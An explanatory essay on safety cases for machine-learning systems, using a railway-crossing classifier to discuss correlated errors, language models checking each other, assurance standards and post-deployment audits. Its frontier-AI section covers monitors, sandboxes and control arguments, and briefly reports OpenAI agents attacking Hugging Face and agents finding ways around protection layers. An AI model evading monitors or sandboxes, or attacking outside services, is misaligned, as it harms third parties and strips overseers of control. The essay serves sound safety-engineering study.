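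Kläs and colleagues give no numerical credit to more sophisticated detectors of unfamiliar inputs, because nobody has a representative sample of unfamiliar inputs to test them on. They still recommend them as a last line of defence. The calculation also covers only the steps up to the warning. Each possible response, such as switching to a simpler algorithm, slowing down, or asking the driver to take over, would need its own failure probability.

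### When two components fail together

The railway could add a second detector that misses 1% of objects. If it fails independently of the camera system, the two together miss 1% of 0.37%, or about 0.004% of occupied images. Even with the upper bound of 1.9%, they miss 0.019%, well below the limit of 0.1%. The safety case would then pass, but only because it assumes that the two systems fail independently.

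For two components that are each wrong with probability e, and whose errors have correlation ρ:

Pr[both wrong] = e² + ρ × e × (1 − e)

| Correlation | Both wrong, if each is wrong on 1% of cases | Compared with independence |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.010% | 1 time |
| 0.01 | 0.020% | 2 times |
| 0.1 | 0.11% | 11 times |
| 0.3 | 0.31% | 31 times |
| 1 | 1.0% | 100 times |

A correlation of 0.01 doubles the joint error rate, though it would usually seem negligible and a test with 2,000 images couldn't detect it. At a correlation of 0.3, each component is wrong on about 31% of the cases that the other gets wrong. If the second detector at the crossing missed 31% of the objects that the camera system missed, both would miss an object in 0.11% of occupied images, slightly above the limit. With the upper bound, the figure would be about 0.6%.

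The errors of two versions of the same classifier can be much more strongly correlated. For example, the old and new crossing classifiers had 11 errors in common, a correlation of about 0.7. Without evidence about joint errors, the only safe assumption is that the pair fails as often as the better component does alone.

Different designs don't guarantee independent errors, because the same conditions can make both components worse. Suppose a camera and a laser scanner each miss 0.5% of objects in clear weather and 10.5% in fog, and fog is present 5% of the time. Each misses 1.0% overall. Even if their errors are independent within each kind of weather, both miss 0.058% of objects, nearly six times the 0.01% expected if their errors were independent overall. The developers can correct for fog by calculating the joint rate for each kind of weather and weighting the results by how often each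 occurs, but they can't do this for shared causes they don't know about.

The signaller's check has the same weakness if the signaller sees only the image the classifier saw. A second camera at another angle would remove some of the shared causes of error, and a sensor that doesn't use light would remove more.

Conventional programs also tend to fail on the same inputs. In Knight and Leveson's 1986 experiment with separately written programs, two or more failed together on 1,255 of a million inputs, roughly ten times as many as would be expected if they failed independently. Separate teams had evidently found some of the same inputs difficult to handle.

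### Shared errors among language models

Developers often use one language model to check another, which raises the same problem. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared many models' answers to multiple-choice questions. For each pair of models, they took the questions both got wrong and counted how often the two chose the same wrong answer.

| Leaderboard | Models | Questions | Same wrong answer, average pair | Expected from random choice |
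|---|---|---|---|---|
| HELM | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |
| Hugging Face | 349 | 12,032 | 42% | 13% |

These figures measure how often two models give the same wrong answer when both are wrong. If two typical HELM models are both wrong on 100 questions, a system that flags disagreements will flag about 40 and accept the other 60. The figures don't measure how often both models are wrong, so they aren't the correlations used in the formula above.

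Models from the same company or with the same basic design shared more errors, but choosing models from different companies didn't reliably prevent this. A Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer on 99.9% of the questions both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public link between them. More accurate models also agreed more often on wrong answers. Faults in the answer key may explain part of this, because two good models that both answer a mislabelled question correctly are counted as sharing an error.

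Shared errors also distort measured error rates when one model grades another. Kim and colleagues used one model as the judge, treating its answers as the answer key for the others. This overstated the accuracy of less accurate models, because wrong answers that matched the key counted as correct. It also understated the accuracy of more accurate models, because their right answers counted as wrong wherever the key was wrong. The researchers recommend checking each pair of judge and model against known answers.

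*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found even closer agreement. Models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. If the models' errors had been independent and each model had been right on 80% of questions, the majority would have been right more than 99% of the time.

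At least one of the 15 models was right on 98.4% of the questions. The paper concludes that better reliability has to come from better models or from grounding their answers in sources, because voting can't identify which model is right. Flagging doesn't require identifying the right model, however. If a system flagged every question on which any two models disagreed, at most 1.6% of questions would get a wrong answer without a flag. It might flag a large share of the questions, so the method would be more suitable for a lawyer who can check them than for a service that has to answer immediately.

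A reviewing model may also accept an error that it wouldn't have made on its own. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) argues that a model adopts wrong answers from another source more readily when they match errors it already tends to make. If two checkers have the same error rate, the better choice is therefore the one whose errors are less like those of the model being checked.

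### Where to place the assurance

Safety engineers disagree about how much of the argument should depend on the model itself. In *AI Assurance Needs a Systems Engineering Approach*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2025) want to replace the goal of "safe AI" with "safe use of AI". They would treat a learned model as an untrusted black box and have other components check it, ideally ones simple enough for engineers to understand completely. *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2025) gives the example of a nuclear reactor, which a protection system can keep within safe limits by measuring a few temperatures, pressures and flows, without modelling the core in detail.

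They are sceptical of safeguards inside the model, and compare adjusting a model to control its own faults with having a fox guard the henhouse. They argue that a language model has a huge number of defects that are each rare, so further training will remove only some of them.

Many guards, however, need to recognise objects, which may again require machine learning. Bloomfield and Rushby acknowledge this and suggest adding layers of simpler or different systems to guard the first guard. *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues, 2024) shows when a simple guard is enough. A factory robot can stop for any obstacle within its braking distance, so a laser is sufficient. A car that has to brake hard for a pedestrian but only slow down slightly for another vehicle needs a guard that can identify the obstacle. The crossing is more like the factory,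 because a train shouldn't proceed if there is any object on the tracks. A radar or a loop of wire under the road can therefore serve as part of the guard, although the loop will miss a person on foot.

A second position is that statistics can provide a guarantee for a model and its monitor together. Bensalem, Cheng and colleagues (2023), in *What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems*, agree that a neural network on its own is unlikely to be safe enough. They propose a monitor that groups past cases by their features and draws a box around each group. The monitor accepts a new prediction if its features fall in a box of correct predictions and rejects it if they fall in a box of errors. The developers then bound the error rate within each box and the probability that a new case falls outside all of them.

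The proposal leaves combining the two bounds to future work, and the bounds could require a lot of data. With Hoeffding's inequality, one of the suggested methods, showing an error rate below 1 in 1,000 takes about 1.5 million cases without an error, and each box would need its own set of cases. The monitor also uses the same features as the network, so it would accept the grey lorry whose features match those of an empty road, unless earlier errors of that kind had already produced a box.

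The crossing's safety case can draw on both positions. It needs a measured rate for the classifier and its flags, which the statistical approach supplies. But the largest improvement in the example came from a second detector, which is more likely to catch what the classifier misses if it shares neither the classifier's camera nor its network. Bensalem and colleagues acknowledge that a single error rate for the perception component is sufficient only if its failures aren't correlated with those of other components.

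Both approaches can miss a hazard that nobody wrote into the requirements. Bloomfield and Rushby attribute modern aircraft accidents to such omissions, and none to a failure to verify the software against its requirements. At the crossing, even a perfect classifier would allow a collision if a car drove onto the tracks after the camera took its picture. No test on labelled images would reveal this hazard, so the hazard analysis has to establish whether the barriers are already down.

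### Numbers for confidence in the argument

Besides the collision rate it claims for the crossing, the railway could give a separate number for its confidence that the argument for that claim is sound. Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, compare this to a weather forecaster who predicts sun and has been right in 95% of such forecasts.

They tried to calculate such a confidence for part of a safety case about advanced AI models and cyberattacks. All seven components of that part had to hold, so 95% confidence in the conclusion required about 99.3% confidence in each (0.993⁷ ≈ 95%). Adding the seven doubts of 0.7% gives almost the same result, a total doubt of 4.9%. They think such high figures are very difficult to justify, especially for judgements about the future, and expect a complete safety case to be harder still.

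For the crossing, 95% confidence in each of the five factors guarantees only 75% confidence that all five are right. Barrett and colleagues point out that separate arguments for the same claim could raise the confidence, and that their seven components all belonged to a single chain of argument. Evidence can also leave a margin, so the collision rate may still be within the limit if one factor is slightly worse than stated and another is much better.

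Bloomfield and Rushby (2020), in *Assurance 2.0*, mostly advise against putting numbers on the strength of evidence. They prefer ratings such as low, medium and high, and a systematic search for "defeaters", which are reasons a claim might not hold. For each item of evidence, the developers ask how likely that evidence would be if the claim were false. For example, people who check test labels they made themselves would probably approve them whether or not the labels were right, so their check deserves little weight.

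A safety case can still state a failure rate. According to Barrett and colleagues, the same two engineers recommend that a safety case for a probability include that probability in its argument. The railway should therefore use numbers for what it has counted and list its other doubts in words. Changing "the labels are probably good" to 97% would make the claim more precise with no more evidence to support it.

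### What the standards ask for

Three documents, all mainly about road vehicles, influence how developers build safety cases. None sets a single acceptable error rate for all systems.

| Document | Subject | What it asks developers to do |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 21448 | Hazards that arise without a malfunction, from performance limits or an incomplete specification | Set acceptance criteria, search for conditions that trigger hazards, test the known ones, show that unknown ones are rare enough, and monitor the vehicle in use |
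| ISO/PAS 8800 | AI components in road vehicles | Derive safety requirements for the component, justify the data, build an assurance argument, and keep checking it during operation |
| UL 4600 | Autonomous products such as driverless cars | Write a safety case, have it independently assessed, and track indicators that show whether its claims still hold |

Bensalem and colleagues complained in 2023 that existing standards gave only high-level principles and left the methods open to interpretation. ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, covers AI in more detail, but developers still have to choose the limit and justify each factor.

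### Safety cases for frontier AI

Developers of frontier AI models, the most capable general-purpose models, have begun to adopt the same idea, though *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes the debate about it as still new. In 2024, Anthropic wrote that a safety case should ideally bound the probability of catastrophe, but the company presented only sketches of such arguments.

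Barrett and colleagues distinguish three kinds of argument: that the model can't cause the harm (inability), that safeguards would prevent it (control), and that the model wouldn't cause it even though it could (trustworthiness). A control argument has the same form as the one for the crossing. It requires estimates of how often the model attempts something harmful, what share of those attempts monitors catch, and how likely it is that someone or something then stops the attempt.

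In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring developers to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning. The company called full safety cases an aspiration, because new and complex behaviour at each level of capability makes it hard to match the rigour of aviation or nuclear power. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, the guidelines cover only this kind of training, not the use of models inside or outside the company.

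The guidelines mainly cover training the model to behave as intended, containing it, and monitoring it. Developers should run a live monitor with high recall, so that it catches a large share of misaligned actions. They should also store tamper-proof records of what agents did and track how often models recognise that they are being tested. The Chinese technology site IT之家, in *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*, adds that several senior managers, each with a veto, should review each safety case. If nobody acknowledges a high-priority alert in time, the training run should pause automatically.

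The automatic pause is a sensible fallback because it works even if the person on call overlooks the alert. It doesn't help when the monitor misses an action, so the argument still depends on the monitor's recall. Measuring recall requires a sample of misaligned actions that the developers found without the monitor. If the monitor caught 95 of 100 such actions, the 95% lower confidence bound on its recall would be about 90%, and that bound would apply only to actions like those in the sample.

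OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) reports that the company has introduced safety cases. It describes using several layers of protection so that if one fails, others can prevent or limit harm. After its agents attacked Hugging Face in July, OpenAI concluded that it shouldn't rely only on sandboxes, the isolated environments in which it runs models. More layers reduce the risk, but a capable agent that looks for a way around one may also find a way around the next, so multiplying the layers' failure rates as if they were independent would be hard to defend.

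### Auditing accepted predictions

Once the crossing system is in use, people check the images it flags but not the ones it accepts. The railway therefore needs to draw a random sample of accepted images and find out what was really on the tracks. If it checked only the accepted images with the lowest confidence scores, it would miss the high-confidence errors.

The sample size depends on what the railway wants to show. The measured selective risk is 0.33%. By the rule of three, 300 accepted images without an error would support an upper limit of 1%, but a system whose risk was still 0.33% would have a 63% chance of making at least one error among them. A larger audit that allows a few errors is more useful. With 1,000 accepted images, four or fewer errors support the same limit, and a system with unchanged risk would pass about three times in four.

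The railway also needs a rule for when to reopen the safety case. If the threshold is seven or more errors in an audit of 1,000 images, an unchanged system will trigger a false alarm in about 5% of audits, and a system whose selective risk has tripled to 1% will trigger an alarm in about 87%. At 10 images a day, each audit takes 100 days. Pooling images from similar crossings would shorten this but could hide a fault at one of them.

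The audit's accuracy depends on the auditors. They shouldn't see the classifier's output before they decide, and they need better evidence than the original image. The railway can also include images with known errors without identifying them to the auditors. If the auditors find 16 of 20 known errors, they catch about 80%, so the measured error rate should be divided by 0.8.

Random audits can't cover the most dangerous error, an unflagged "clear" on an occupied crossing, because it is too rare. With the factors in the example, it happens about once in 300,000 trains, or once in eight years at one crossing. The railway should instead examine every case in which another sensor detected an object. A hundred crossings would have about 3,700 such cases a year, or 37 each, which would provide the 3,000 occupied images in about ten months.

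This sample leaves out any object that the other sensor missed. To estimate how often both sensors fail together, the railway needs a third source that can identify those cases. Cameras on the front of trains and reports from drivers would supply some of them.

### Findings that reopen the case

A safety case needs a list of findings that would invalidate it, agreed before the system goes into service. Otherwise the people who want to keep the system running will decide afterwards whether a finding matters. Bloomfield and Rushby distinguish evidence that contradicts a claim from a discovery that the supporting evidence was too weak or didn't apply. At the crossing, an accident would contradict the claim, while a fault in the test labels would undermine the evidence for it.

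| Finding | Claim affected | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Seven or more errors in 1,000 audited images | Errors, flags | Restrict use until the developers find the cause |
| The camera system and the second detector miss the same object | Remaining protection | Stop assuming independence and recalculate |
| The signaller approves more than 5% of flagged test images that show an obstacle | Fallback | Send fewer false alarms, or stop the train after every flag |
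| More night trains than stated | Conditions | Reweight the error rates |
| Faulty labels in the original test | Errors, flags | Correct the labels and recalculate |
| A new camera or a retrained classifier | All measured factors | Run a new test |

If independent detectors would be very unlikely to miss the same object in the first year, one such miss is a good reason to doubt that they fail independently, and the railway should investigate without waiting for a second. One joint miss may not prove that the system has become unsafe, because two detectors with a joint error rate of 1 in 10,000 will occasionally miss the same object even if the safety case is right.

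During the investigation, the signalling system can treat every image as "not clear" and leave each decision to a signaller. This is slow, but it keeps trains running without relying on the claim in doubt.
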